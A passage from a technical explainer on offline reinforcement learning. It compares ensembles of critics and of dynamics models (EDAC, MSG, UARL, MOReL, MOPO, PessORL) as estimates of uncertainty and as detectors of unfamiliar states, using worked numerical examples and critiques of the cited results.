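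Hopper needed 200 to 500 critics, Walker2d (a walking robot) 20 to 100, and HalfCheetah 10. An and colleagues attribute the large numbers to critics that extrapolate in the same direction. Suppose all critics give the same value at a recorded action, and the action then changes by a small distance k in some direction. Each critic's output changes by about k times its slope in that direction, so the standard deviation of the outputs is about k times the standard deviation of the slopes. If k is 3, slopes of 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0 and 2.0 give a standard deviation of only 0.2, even though the data contains no information about the new action, while slopes of 2, −1, 0, 3 and 1 give 4.7.

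The paper's second algorithm, EDAC (ensemble-diversified actor-critic), makes the critics' slopes differ. For each recorded action, it computes the direction in which each critic's value rises fastest and penalizes pairs of critics whose directions are similar. EDAC needed 50 critics on Hopper and 10 on the other two robots, and its average score was 85.2. On Hopper it used 1.8 gigabytes of graphics memory, compared with 5.1 for SAC-N with 500 critics.

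The best weight for the penalty depends on the data. With 50 critics on the mediocre Hopper data, increasing the weight from 0 to 1 raised the score from 7.3 to 101.6. On data from a random policy, the same change lowered the score from 25.3 to 6.7. An offline agent cannot run live trials to find the right weight.

On expert data for Walker2d, the spread of EDAC's critics clearly distinguished the behavior policy's actions (1.2) from random actions (10.5). A simpler method that directly rewarded disagreement between critics gave larger spreads, 10.6 and 15.1, but these are much harder to tell apart. Its return was also far lower, at 368 compared with 5,236 for EDAC.

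The measurement used recorded states, so it is evidence about OOD actions, not OOD states. EDAC's penalty also varies only the action, so it doesn't make the critics disagree at unfamiliar states. Because the penalty creates some of the disagreement, the spread depends on the penalty's weight, which the designer chooses, as well as on the missing data.

### Training on unrecorded actions

SAC-N and EDAC compute value targets only for recorded state-action pairs. PBRL (pessimistic bootstrapping, 2022) also trains the critics on OOD actions. *Pessimistic Value Iteration for Multi-Task Data Sharing in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes an extension that shares data between tasks and reduces to the single-task case when there is only one dataset.

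For a recorded transition, each critic's target is

r + γ · [Q(s′, a′) − β₁ Γ(s′, a′)]

where Γ is the spread of the ensemble and β₁ sets the size of the deduction. The next action a′ comes from the learned policy. This target penalizes uncertainty about the next step, but Bai and colleagues found it insufficient to control the values of OOD actions.

They therefore take a recorded state, draw an action from the learned policy, and train each critic toward its own current output minus β₂ times the spread Γ. They use the critic's own output because the dataset has no reward or next state for this action. With β₂ = 0.1, a spread of 28 lowers the target by 2.8 and a spread of 1.6 lowers it by 0.16. Subtracting the same amount from every critic's target lowers the ensemble's mean but preserves its disagreement. Since early spreads are unreliable, β₂ starts large and decreases during training.

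Bai and colleagues draw all the states in the extra samples from the dataset, so only the actions are unfamiliar. This keeps the method offline but gives the critics no training at positions like the one after the gust, so any disagreement between the critics there still comes from extrapolation.

### When disagreement matches the elliptical width

*Uncertainty-Aware Rank-One MIMO Q Network Framework for Accelerated Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Nguyen, Luu and colleagues, 2026) credits PBRL with showing that the spread of bootstrapped critics, each given a slightly different version of the data, estimates the elliptical width used as a penalty in linear MDPs. This match depends on conditions that a short calculation can identify.

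Suppose the features φ are fixed, the value is linear in them, and the training targets have independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. Each ensemble member draws its initial weights w₀ from a standard normal distribution and adds fresh noise εᵢ, also with a standard deviation of 1, to every target yᵢ. It then minimizes

Σ (yᵢ + εᵢ − φᵢᵀw)² + |w − w₀|²

The second term pulls the weights toward their starting point. The solution is w = Λ⁻¹(Σ φᵢ(yᵢ + εᵢ) + w₀), where Λ = I + Σ φᵢφᵢᵀ as before. Across members, w has covariance Λ⁻¹, so the standard deviation of the prediction φᵀw is √(φᵀ Λ⁻¹ φ). With many members, the spread therefore equals the elliptical width apart from the scaling factor β.

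Most deep ensembles differ only in their initial weights. Without the added noise, the covariance shrinks to Λ⁻². Without the pull toward w₀ as well, training removes all disagreement in every direction that the data covers. The difference is easiest to see for a single state-action pair with n visits and its own feature:

| Visits | Noise and pull | Pull only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
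| 24 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 99 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0 |

The last column assumes that training runs until the fit is perfect. A single visit to a pair is then enough to make every member agree, however noisy the outcome was. We can therefore use the ensemble to tell only whether a pair has been visited, not how often.

The road example changes in the same way. With 100 stops on a dry road and 100 on a wet one, a fully trained linear ensemble without added noise has no spread on the dry road, the wet road, or the half-dry, half-wet road. If all 200 stops were on the mixed road, the members would still disagree about the fully dry road, with a spread of 0.707, the same limit that the elliptical width approached.

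A neural network's features change during training, so even an ensemble trained with noise and regularized toward its initial weights has no exact match. Networks stopped early probably fall between the columns of the table.

### Shared and independent targets

SAC-N gives every critic the same target. *Why So Pessimistic?* (Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum, 2022) argues that each critic should instead compute its target from its own value at the next state. The agent would apply pessimism only when it uses the ensemble to improve the policy.

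The spread behaves like an accumulated width when the critics train on independent targets, and more like a one-step width when they share a target. Suppose a familiar state s leads, with a reward of 0, to the position after the gust, where the critics output 12, 61, 35, 80 and 22. With γ = 0.9, the independent targets at s are 10.8, 54.9, 31.5, 72.0 and 19.8. Once the critics fit them, the spread at s is about 25, which gives advance warning. If the minimum is the shared target, all five critics train toward 10.8, so they have a low mean and almost no spread at s.

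Shared pessimism can also raise values, because changing a network's output at one input changes it at others. For example, a straight line through two points at x = 1 and x = 2, both with a value of 10, also has a value of 10 at x = 0. If pessimism lowers the point at x = 2 to 6, the line's value at x = 0 rises to 14.

Ghasemipour and colleagues prove a version of this for infinitely wide networks, which behave like linear regression with fixed features. Let C be a matrix that describes how the value at each next pair (s′, π(s′)) responds to the targets at the recorded pairs. Let u be the part of the initial random output at the next pairs that training does not determine. Repeated backups multiply it by B = I + γC + γ²C² + …, which converges if γC is small enough. After many rounds, the pessimistic estimate equals the ordinary ensemble mean minus one of these deductions:

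Independent targets: √E[(Bu)²]

Shared targets: B · √E[u²]

E averages over initial weights, and the squares and roots apply to each entry separately. With independent targets, the deduction is a standard deviation, so it cannot be negative. With shared targets, the deduction can be negative because it multiplies positive numbers by a matrix, B, that may have negative entries. For example, suppose √E[u²] is 1 at the current pair and 4 at another pair, and the current pair's row of B is (1, −0.5). The deduction with shared targets is 1 − 0.5 × 4 = −1, and subtracting it raises the estimate by 1. With independent targets, the deduction is √(1 + 4), or about 2.2, if the two entries of u vary independently.

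To check that this can happen outside the theorem, they generated random tasks with linear critics. States and actions each had 30 dimensions, the discount factor was 0.5, and every dataset had 25 transitions. They ran 1,000 simulations and discarded those in which the backups might diverge. The shared deduction raised the value of at least one next pair in 221 of the remaining runs, or at least 22% of them. The rate could be much lower on a large dataset, because 25 transitions is very few for states and actions with 60 dimensions combined.

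Their algorithm, MSG, uses independent targets and trains the policy to maximize the critics' mean value estimate minus a multiple of their standard deviation. They tested it on mazes where a simulated four-legged robot is rewarded only for reaching the goal. The recorded runs follow arbitrary paths, so the agent has to combine parts of different runs. On two datasets for the largest maze, MSG with 64 critics scored 72.6 and 71.4, compared with 39.6 and 47.5 for IQL, the best earlier method in their comparison. With four critics, MSG scored 46.8 and 58.2. Versions with shared targets failed on the medium and large mazes with either number of critics, even though their code differed from MSG's by only two lines.

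The results for running and walking robots are less clear. With four critics, a shared minimum did about as well as MSG, and increasing the number to 64 lowered the shared minimum's score substantially on 7 of 12 datasets. But An and colleagues got excellent scores on similar datasets with shared targets and up to 500 critics. Shared targets may do less harm when the data closely follows one policy than when value estimates must pass through many backups across different runs.

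Independent targets matter more for detection than for control. An agent with shared targets can earn a high return even if its critics show little spread at a state that leads to out-of-distribution states, because pessimism has lowered their mean estimate there. A detector that uses only the spread would fail to flag that state.

### Critic variance as an explicit alarm

All these algorithms use disagreement to train a better policy. *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (Danesh, Wabartha et al., 2025) uses it to decide whether to deploy a policy. Its method, UARL, trains a policy on simulated data and collects a small dataset from the environment where the policy will run. If the critics' variance on that dataset is above a threshold, the designer does not deploy the policy, and UARL widens the range of simulated conditions,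 trains further and tests again.

Here, OOD means an environment with different physics, such as a heavier robot or a more slippery floor. As on the icy road, the interval around a given state and action stays the same after such a change, so extra weight can affect the critics' outputs only if it brings the robot into different states or leads it to take different actions. Danesh and colleagues argue that a change in physics shifts the true value function and that the ensemble's variance will reliably detect the shift, but the shift does not alter the trained critics.

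UARL encourages disagreement with a second dataset from altered simulations. On this data, a penalty discourages each critic from matching its own backup target:

exp(−(Q(s, a) − target)² / 2δ²)

With δ = 0.01, the penalty is 1 when a critic matches its target exactly and about 0.01 when it is off by 0.03. Larger errors barely reduce the penalty further. The penalty applies to each critic separately, so all of them could move away from their targets in the same direction and still give similar values.

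In tests on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, Danesh and colleagues increased the robot's mass in steps and twice widened the range of familiar masses. UARL's variance separated familiar from unfamiliar masses at every stage. EDAC separated them well after the first widening but rarely after the second. DARL, a method based on distance from the data, separated them only before any widening. PBRL and a related method, RORL, failed to separate them. An ensemble that supports a good policy can thus be a poor detector. The comparison probably favours UARL, because UARL's loss uses data from altered simulations to separate familiar from unfamiliar conditions.

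The description of the alarm threshold is inconsistent. The text sets the threshold at the 5th percentile of the variances from 100 familiar runs and classifies anything higher as OOD, which would flag about 95% of familiar runs. A caption instead describes the 95% interval of those variances, so Danesh and colleagues probably meant a threshold near the top of the familiar range.

The UARL experiments also included a real four-legged robot, ANYmal-D. The robot first made ten runs under a safe controller. After training with simulated changes in body mass of up to 1 kg, the critics' variance on those runs was too high, so the policy failed the test. After further training with changes of up to 3 kg, it passed. The robot then walked on concrete, carpet and a smooth resin floor for 60 seconds at a time, including with a 3 kg payload, and completed every trial. These trials show that the approved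 policy worked, but not that the rejected one would have failed. The test also evaluates a whole dataset before deployment, whereas an alarm during a run would have to evaluate each state as it arrives.

### Cheaper estimates of the spread

Training dozens of critics is slow. In experiments by Ghasemipour and colleagues, training with 64 separate critics ran at 11% of the speed of training with one. Two more recent methods avoid most of this slowdown.

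Many algorithms already have two critics, and Zhang, Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, estimate a spread from them. With two outputs, their standard deviation is half the difference between them:

½ · |Q₁ − Q₂|

Zhang and colleagues subtract this spread once from the mean, which gives the smaller of the two critics' outputs. For outputs of 12 and 22, the mean is 17, the spread is 5 and the lower bound is 12. This minimum is familiar, but the agent uses it in a new way. During training, an auxiliary policy moves the learned policy's action a short distance in the direction that raises the lower bound fastest. The agent uses the adjusted action in its backups and when it updates the policy. The distance shrinks to zero as training continues.

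Adding the auxiliary policy to TD3+BC reduced the average error in value estimates from 132.9 to 17.5 on one HalfCheetah dataset, and from 110.9 to 64.3 on one dataset for the largest maze. The total score over six maze datasets rose from 163.8 to 425.6. Some of the summary percentages are unreliable. For example, Zhang and colleagues report a 14.5% gain on two robotic-hand tasks, but their table shows the total rising from 9.9 to 124.6.

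The spread between two critics is too noisy for a reliable alarm. In the driving example, the five critics' outputs after the gust include 12, 22 and 80. The pair 12 and 22 has a spread of 5, while the pair 12 and 80 has a spread of 34. If the outputs are normally distributed, the two-critic spread is less than a tenth of the true standard deviation in about one case in nine. This noise can be acceptable in training, where it averages out over many updates, but a detector may have only a single state to work from.

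Nguyen and colleagues keep more critics but have them share most of their weights. In each layer, all the critics share one weight matrix W, and each critic has its own two vectors, r and s. A critic's weight matrix is W multiplied entry by entry by the matrix rsᵀ, which has rank one because all its rows are multiples of the same vector. For a layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs, ten separate critics need 655,360 weights, not counting constant terms. The rank-one version needs 70,656, made up of 65,536 shared weights and 512 for each critic. One pass through the network computes all the critics' outputs, and the smallest is used as the lower bound. The paper was posted in 2026, but its journal identifier is from 2024, so the work is older than the posting date.

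Nguyen and colleagues claim that this network can quantify uncertainty as well as a full ensemble with little more computation than a single network, and they report leading results on D4RL. Earlier results from Ghasemipour and colleagues give reason to doubt the claim. They tested batch ensembles, which use the same rank-one idea, and found them the best of three efficient designs on running and walking robots. In the mazes, all three designs failed with most settings, possibly because a change in the shared matrix affects every critic at once and makes their errors more alike than those of separate networks. Nguyen and colleagues also train all the critics toward a target based on the smallest critic estimate, a shared target of the kind that Ghasemipour and colleagues criticize.

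### Why the spread has no proven coverage rate

An interval's coverage rate is defined over repeated data collection, but an ensemble trains many times on one dataset. Even in the theorem for infinitely wide networks, the ensemble's spread has no term for reward noise. Doubling that noise would make the mean less accurate without changing the spread. Resampling the dataset for each critic or adding noise to its targets would address this source of error, at least in the linear case.

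Critics with the same architecture can also share a bias. Five straight lines fitted to the earlier braking distances would give nearly the same wrong prediction at 100 km/h, whatever their starting weights. Ghasemipour and colleagues acknowledge that a network can be fundamentally biased or the data too narrow. They therefore add a separate penalty on the policy's actions, which they found could be necessary when the data came only from an expert.

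An agent that searches for actions with a high lower bound favours actions whose estimated values happen to be high and on which the critics happen to agree. The critics' spread at the selected action is therefore likely to be too small, even if it would be about right for an action chosen in advance. Value iteration had a similar problem when it reused transitions, but splitting the data is not a simple remedy here because the critics and the policy train together.

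The multiples of the standard deviation that work in practice do not correspond to any stated probability either. MSG subtracts 4 or 8 standard deviations. If the ensemble correctly described a normal distribution for the true value, that value would fall more than 4 standard deviations below the mean only about 3 times in 100,000. Ghasemipour and colleagues tuned the multiple for the policy's return, which does not establish how often the interval contains the true value. EDAC's spread on random actions was 10.5, less than 3% of the average value estimate of 392. Disagreement this small may identify the unfamiliar actions while greatly understating the error in their values.

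Ghasemipour and colleagues note that provably correct methods typically require a finite set of states and actions or a linear structure. For a deep ensemble, a spread of 28 is evidence that a state is less familiar than one with a spread of 1.6, but no theorem gives the probability that the true value lies within 28 of the mean.

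## Estimating intervals with ensembles of dynamics models

Critics learn from targets that include their own estimates, so an error at one state can spread to others. A dynamics model has an easier task because it predicts the next state from the current state and action, and every recorded transition includes the actual next state. Disagreement among dynamics models is therefore a more direct sign of how well the data determines the next state, though it doesn't measure how much that state matters for the return.

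### Training the models

Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, describe an ensemble on which many later methods build. They designed it for agents that keep collecting data, but its training needs only recorded transitions. Each neural network takes a state and an action and outputs a normal distribution for the next state, with a mean μ and a variance σ² for each measurement. For a single measurement s′, training minimizes the sum over the recorded transitions of

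(s′ − μ)² / σ² + ln σ²

The first term penalizes errors in the predicted mean, but less heavily where the predicted variance is large. The second term penalizes large variances, so the network can't minimize the loss by predicting a large variance everywhere. If the squared errors for a given kind of state average 4, the sum is smallest when σ² is 4. In familiar states, the network therefore learns how widely outcomes vary around its predicted mean.

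Each network trains on its own dataset, made by drawing N transitions with replacement from the N recorded ones. This repeats some transitions and leaves out about 37% of them. Chua and colleagues found five networks sufficient in all their experiments.

Resampling makes the models' disagreement depend on how noisy the outcomes are and how many the dataset contains. This isn't true of fully trained critics that differ only in their initial weights. If outcomes at one spot scatter by 30 cm, the averages of different resamples differ by about 13 cm when the dataset has 4 outcomes and by 0.3 cm when it has 10,000.

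### Separating noise from disagreement

The networks' normal distributions together form one prediction, a mixture that gives each network equal weight. Its variance splits exactly into two parts:

total variance = average of the σᵢ² + variance of the μᵢ

The first part estimates aleatoric uncertainty, the noise that each network predicts. The second part is the disagreement between the networks, which indicates a lack of data.

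Suppose five networks predict how far a car will be from the centre of its lane one second from now. The table compares the windy bridge, which the drivers crossed thousands of times, with the unfamiliar position after the gust. Distances are in centimetres and variances in square centimetres.

| State | Predicted means | Noise | Disagreement | Total variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windy bridge | 10, 11, 9, 10, 10 | 900 | 0.4 | 900.4 |
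| After the gust | 60, 110, 150, 90, 140 | 100 | 1,080 | 1,180 |

The total standard deviations are 30 cm and 34 cm, so a detector that used them could hardly distinguish the two states. The standard deviations of the means are 0.6 cm and 33 cm, which clearly separate the two states.

The noise estimate is also unreliable in unfamiliar states. Chua and colleagues warn that a network's predicted variance takes arbitrary values on out-of-distribution inputs because training never constrained it there. The 100 in the second row could equally have been 1 or 10,000.

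### MOReL's detector and the HALT state

Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, use a learned dynamics model in a detector that labels each state-action pair as known or unknown. They define these labels using total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. For example, if the only possible outcomes are a skid and no skid, and the model gives a skid a probability of 4% when the true probability is 10%, the distance is 0.06.

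A state-action pair is known if the agent can guarantee that the model's next-state distribution is within a total variation distance α of the true one. Every other pair is unknown, even if the model happens to be accurate there. A pair missing from the dataset can still be known if nearby data and sound assumptions, such as a law of physics, support the guarantee. In a task with few states, visit counts can provide this guarantee.

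MOReL then builds a pessimistic MDP for training. Known pairs behave as the learned model predicts. Unknown pairs lead to an artificial state called HALT. The agent can never leave HALT and receives a reward of −κ at every step there. With κ = 1 and γ = 0.9, HALT has a value of −10. A policy trained in this MDP learns to avoid unknown pairs unless every alternative is worse.

### What MOReL's theorem guarantees

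Suppose that rewards lie between −R and R and that κ = R. Let J(π) be a policy's true return and Ĵ(π) its return in the pessimistic MDP. Let D be the total variation distance between the true and learned distributions of starting states. Theorem 1 has two inequalities:

Ĵ(π) ≤ J(π) + 2R·D/(1 − γ) + 2γR·α/(1 − γ)²

Ĵ(π) ≥ J(π) − 2R·D/(1 − γ) − 2γR·α/(1 − γ)² − 2R·E[γ^T]/(1 − γ)

The first inequality means that the pessimistic MDP overestimates a policy's value by at most the sum of two terms, one for error in the starting states and one for model error at known pairs. The second means that it underestimates the value by at most the same sum plus a term for unknown pairs.

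The term with α grows quickly as the horizon gets longer. At each step, the model and the real environment send the agent to different states with probability up to α. Once they diverge, the rewards can differ by up to 2R at every later step. With R = 1 and α = 0.01, the term is 1.8 for γ = 0.9, where returns range from −10 to 10. For γ = 0.99, it is 198 and returns range from −100 to 100, so the theorem guarantees almost nothing.

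In the last term, T is the hitting time, the first step at which the policy reaches an unknown pair in the real environment. Until then, the pessimistic MDP does not penalize the policy. Afterwards, the agent gets −R per step in HALT, when it might have earned R per step in the real environment. The later this difference starts, the more discounting reduces it. With R = 1 and γ = 0.9, the term is 20 if the policy reaches an unknown pair immediately, 7.0 if it does so at step 10 and 0.1 at step 50. If the policy never reaches one, T is infinite and the term is zero.

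Combining the inequalities bounds how much worse the learned policy is than the best one. The only hitting time in this bound is that of the best policy, so gaps in the data that the best policy never reaches do not loosen it, as with single-policy coverage. Using the hitting time can also give a tighter bound than using the share of time spent at unknown pairs. If the best policy reaches an unknown pair at step 20 and visits only unknown pairs from then on, the hitting-time term is 2.4, while a bound based on its share of time gives 24, which is more than the whole range of returns. Kidambi and colleagues prove that no offline algorithm can do much better in the worst case.

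Like the guarantee for VI-LCB, Theorem 1 covers only returns from the starting states. But the label on a pair still holds after a gust pushes the car off course, because it bounds the model's error at that pair regardless of how the car got there. The ideal detector is therefore useful during a run as well as in training.

### Replacing the guarantee with a threshold

Nobody can compute the distance to the true transition rule for a neural network in a continuous task. In practice, MOReL therefore trains four networks with different initial weights and different orders of training data, and measures the largest distance between any two of their predicted means:

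disc(s, a) = max over i, j of ‖fᵢ(s, a) − fⱼ(s, a)‖

A pair is unknown if this discrepancy exceeds a threshold. In the driving example, the discrepancy would be 2 cm on the bridge and 90 cm after the gust.

With this substitution, the guarantee of Theorem 1 no longer applies. The models, like critics, can all make similar wrong predictions, so the error on a pair labelled known can be arbitrarily large.

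The distance between two models' predicted means also differs from the distance between their predicted probability distributions. Suppose the means are 4 cm apart. If each model predicts a standard deviation of 1 cm, the total variation distance between the predictions is 0.95, almost the maximum of 1. If each predicts a standard deviation of 30 cm, the total variation distance is only 0.05. MOReL's practical detector computes the same discrepancy in both cases. When the models predict several measurements, those with large numerical values can also dominate the discrepancy.

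Kidambi and colleagues set the threshold to the mean discrepancy over all recorded pairs plus β standard deviations. They tune β between zero and the value at which the threshold equals the largest of these discrepancies. During planning, a simulated run ends with a large negative reward if its discrepancy crosses the threshold.

They also tested several thresholds on Hopper, each a multiple of the largest discrepancy in the dataset:

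| Threshold | Return in pessimistic MDP | Real return |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 × largest | 1,315 | 2,082 |
| 0.2 × largest | 2,480 | 3,244 |
| 0.5 × largest | 3,075 | 3,360 |
| 1 × largest | 3,543 | 3,596 |
| 5 × largest | 3,246 | 3,028 |
| No detector | 3,656 | 2,810 |

With a low threshold, many simulated runs end early and the agent learns slowly. With a very high threshold or no detector, the simulated return exceeds the real one, which suggests that the policy exploits the model's errors. The best threshold equals the largest recorded discrepancy, so it flags none of the training data. It might still flag many new in-distribution states, since models usually agree more closely on transitions they trained on. Conformal calibration avoids this problem by using held-out data.

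MOReL achieved the highest average return on 12 of 20 datasets from simulated robots, compared with 5 for the next best method. But Kidambi and colleagues chose hyperparameters partly by using runs in the simulator, which is the real environment for these tasks. A hospital or a car maker could not safely do the same, so the results show how well MOReL can perform with a well-chosen threshold, but not how to choose one from fixed data.

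### A graded penalty instead of a halt

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, developed a similar method at the same time. Instead of ending a simulated run, MOPO subtracts a penalty from the reward in proportion to the model's uncertainty u(s, a):

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ·u(s, a)

The justification begins with an exact formula for the gap between a policy's return in the model and its real return. At each step, the model's next-state distribution and the real one may have different average values under the true value function. The gap is γ times the discounted sum of these differences along the policy's path in the model. If u bounds the model's error everywhere and λ is large enough to convert that error into a loss of value, the penalized return never exceeds the true return.

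For example, suppose the car's motion is deterministic, the model's position error is at most 4 cm, and the value changes by at most 0.5 per centimetre. With γ = 0.9, λ = 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and the penalty is 0.45 × 4 = 1.8. A designer can rarely verify a limit on how fast the value changes, so Yu and colleagues prefer total variation distance, which requires only bounded rewards. The necessary λ then grows in proportion to 1/(1 − γ).

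A graded penalty allows a policy to cross a short unfamiliar stretch if the reward beyond it is high enough. Suppose a route earns 1 per step forever, which is worth 10 for γ = 0.9, but its first three steps are unfamiliar and carry a penalty of 2 each. The discounted penalties total 5.4, which leaves a value of 4.6. A familiar route earns 0.3 per step and is worth 3, so MOPO takes the unfamiliar route. In MOReL with κ = 1, the first unfamiliar step leads to HALT, so the unfamiliar route is worth 1 − 9 = −8 and the agent takes the familiar one.

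The theory assumes that u is a valid error bound, but the implementation estimates it from the networks' predicted variances. He (2023), in *A Survey on Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gives the formula as

u(s, a) = max over i of ‖Σᵢ(s, a)‖

where Σᵢ is the matrix of variances that network i predicts. This measures the noise part of the uncertainty. In the driving example, u would be 900 on the familiar bridge and 100 after the gust, so MOPO would penalize the familiar state nine times as heavily. The penalty can still work in simulated robots with little randomness, where a large predicted variance probably reflects a poor fit. It would be a bad alarm in a noisy environment.

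Later descriptions don't always make this distinction. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, describes MOPO-style penalties as typically based on ensemble disagreement, which fits some later variants better than the original. *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) more cautiously calls the practical penalties heuristics for bounding the model's error. Lu and colleagues compared several of these heuristics in 2022.

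Over 12 D4RL datasets, Kidambi and colleagues report an average score of 64.4 for MOReL and 36.6 for MOPO. MOPO scored higher on all four HalfCheetah datasets and MOReL on the other eight. The two methods also differ in their planning algorithms, so the gap doesn't show that halting is better than a graded penalty. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) notes that MOPO often fails to reach expert performance even when the dataset contains it. In Kidambi and colleagues' results, for example, MOPO scored 23.7 on Hopper data that mixes expert and mediocre runs, while MOReL scored 108.7.

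### Scoring states directly

MOReL and MOPO both assess state-action pairs. Li, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Dealing with the Unknown*, compute a score for the state itself in their method, PessORL (pessimistic offline reinforcement learning). They train five dynamics models, average the disagreement over the actions that the policy might take, and use the result as the state's uncertainty:

u(s) = E over a from π of [(1/n) Σ (fᵢ(s, a) − f̄(s, a))²]

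Here fᵢ(s, a) is the mean change in state that model i predicts, f̄ is the average of these predictions over the n models, and the square is summed over measurements. The score leaves out the predicted noise, so PessORL would give the bridge a score of 0.4 and the position after the gust a score of 1,080.

As with widths from counts, averaging over the policy's actions can give a familiar state a high score because of one unfamiliar action. If the disagreement before the bend is 1 for braking and 400 for accelerating, the state's score is 80.8 under a policy that accelerates with probability 0.2 and otherwise brakes, but 1 under a policy that always brakes.

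PessORL uses the scores in training. It samples a set of states and divides each state's score by the total, which gives a probability distribution ζ over suspect states. Scores of 1, 3 and 16 become probabilities of 0.05, 0.15 and 0.80. PessORL then adds the following term to the critic's training loss, which comes from CQL:

ε · [ln Σ ζ(s)·exp(V(s)) − average of V over the dataset]

Minimizing this term lowers values at the sampled states and raises them at recorded states, which encourages the policy to return to familiar states. PessORL adjusts ε automatically, increasing it while the difference in brackets exceeds a chosen threshold.

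The exponential directs most of the downward pressure at states with high values. If all three sampled states have a value of 5, they receive pressure in proportion to their probabilities. If the most familiar state, which has a probability of 0.05, has a value of 10 instead, it receives 89% of the pressure. Li and colleagues see this weighting as an advantage because it makes the method less dependent on accurate uncertainty estimates. The weighting can also lower a familiar state's value more than an unfamiliar one's, although the second part of the term partly offsets this for recorded states.

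The choice of sampled states matters too. For the robot tasks, each measurement's range extends ten standard deviations either side of its mean in the current batch. If sampling is uniform and a state has 17 measurements, the chance that all of them fall within three standard deviations of their means is about one in a billion. Almost every sample is then far from the data and may be physically impossible, so the critic gets little direct training on states just outside the data, such as the car's position after the gust.

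### PessORL's theorems and results

PessORL proves two theorems. The first states that the learned value is at most the true value at every state, assuming that the agent knows the reward function and transition rule exactly and that ε is small enough relative to the weight of CQL's own penalty. The second states that, if ε is large enough, the average learned value is lower over the suspect states than over the recorded ones, though individual suspect states can still have high values.

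These assumptions are weakest where the dataset is empty. Missing data would not matter to an agent that knew the exact transition rule. When finite data introduces errors, Li and colleagues prove the lower bound only for recorded states and actions, and say that no bound is possible elsewhere. Their proofs also divide by the dataset's density at each state, which is zero for states absent from the data. The theorems therefore explain the direction of the penalty but provide no error bound for unseen states.

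PessORL's average score was higher than CQL's on 22 of 24 tasks with simulated robots and robotic hands. The two methods' reported spreads overlap on 19 of those 22. On mediocre Hopper data, for example, PessORL scored 76.4 ± 4.8 and CQL 63.0 ± 8.6. PessORL's higher averages on nearly every task suggest that the improvement is real but usually small.

A maze experiment tests unfamiliar states more directly by starting the agent at random points, whereas the dataset's roughly 1,000 expert runs all share the same starting point and goal. PessORL earned higher returns than the other methods in both mazes. Maps of the mazes show high uncertainty scores where the data is sparse and low scores where it is dense. This is good evidence that the detector works in a maze with two position coordinates, but Li and colleagues say they cannot guarantee precise estimates in high-dimensional spaces.

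When Li and colleagues replaced ζ with a uniform distribution, returns on mediocre Hopper and Walker2d data fell below those of both PessORL and CQL. Subtracting the models' disagreement directly from the action values also did worse than CQL. A rough uncertainty estimate may therefore be good enough to choose which states' values to penalize during training, even if it is too inaccurate to serve as an interval width.

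### Choosing between value and dynamics intervals

Disagreement among dynamics models is suited to checking whether the current state is familiar. It depends only on predictions of the next step, so a distant unfamiliar state doesn't widen the interval at a familiar one. A value interval can provide advance warning of that distant state, but it doesn't show which state caused the uncertainty.

A dynamics interval doesn't show how much an error in the predicted state would affect the return. Models may disagree by a metre about a car's position in an empty car park, where the error hardly matters, but a disagreement of only 5 cm beside a cliff edge could be fatal. Critics can reflect this difference because they estimate returns. However, they can also agree on a value when the next state is highly uncertain, for instance because all the plausible outcomes earn the same reward. Disagreement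 between dynamics models also misses uncertainty about the reward, unless the models predict rewards too.

With a dynamics ensemble, unlike with critics alone, the agent can also compare the observed next state with the predicted one after each step. Suppose all five models predict that one second of braking will reduce the car's speed by 7 metres per second, with a standard deviation of 0.3. On the icy road, the car slows by only 1.5 metres per second. Disagreement was low before the step, but the outcome is 18 standard deviations from the prediction, so the check can raise an alarm, though only after the car has started to skid. The check needs the noise estimate as well as the disagreement, because a deviation that is unusual on a calm road may be normal on a windy bridge.

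Yu and colleagues argue that dynamics models are easier to train well than value functions, because every transition provides a full next state to learn from, even when rewards are rare, and the targets stay fixed during training. They also write that bootstrap ensembles perform poorly for value-based methods. Later results weaken this second claim, since SAC-N, EDAC and MSG all trained strong policies with ensembles of critics. Dynamics models still avoid the problem with shared targets, however.

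Dynamics ensembles usually need fewer networks than critic ensembles. MOReL uses four and PessORL five, fewer than SAC-N or EDAC needed. However, each dynamics network predicts every measurement of the next state, while a critic predicts a single value. For a camera image, that could mean thousands of pixels, many of them irrelevant to the task. A designer can also train a dynamics ensemble separately, attach it to an existing policy, and keep it if the reward changes. Critics estimate the return of a particular policy under a particular reward, so they must be retrained if either changes.

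Long horizons are difficult for both dynamics models and critics. To look many steps ahead, an agent can run each dynamics model forward on its own predictions and compare where the simulated runs end up. In one version, described by Chua and colleagues, each run uses the same model throughout, so the agent can still separate noise from disagreement between models many steps ahead. But errors accumulate. If two models differ by 1 cm at each step and the environment enlarges existing differences by 10% per step, their predictions are 57 cm apart after 20 steps. If the environment instead shrinks differences by 20% per step, the gap never exceeds 5 cm. In an unstable task, the interval can therefore become too wide to be useful even when every state is fairly familiar. Critics don't run a model forward, but they pass errors back through just as many backups.

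More recent work addresses this weakness during training. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) describes a robot model that trains autoregressively, so it learns to predict from its own earlier predictions. This exposes the model to the errors it will meet in long simulated runs, whereas one-step training always starts from a recorded state. The policy then learns from simulated runs with a MOPO-style penalty. Because this penalty is on epistemic uncertainty, it is closer than the original MOPO penalty to what a detector of unfamiliar states needs.

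Other methods have dropped the uncertainty estimate. According to He, COMBO, a 2021 successor to MOPO, did so because these estimates can be inaccurate and hard to obtain. It instead lowers the values of state-action pairs from simulated runs and raises those of recorded pairs. This can produce a cautious policy, but it gives no interval width to monitor at deployment, so the designer would have to train a separate detector.

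## Setting the alarm threshold with held-out data

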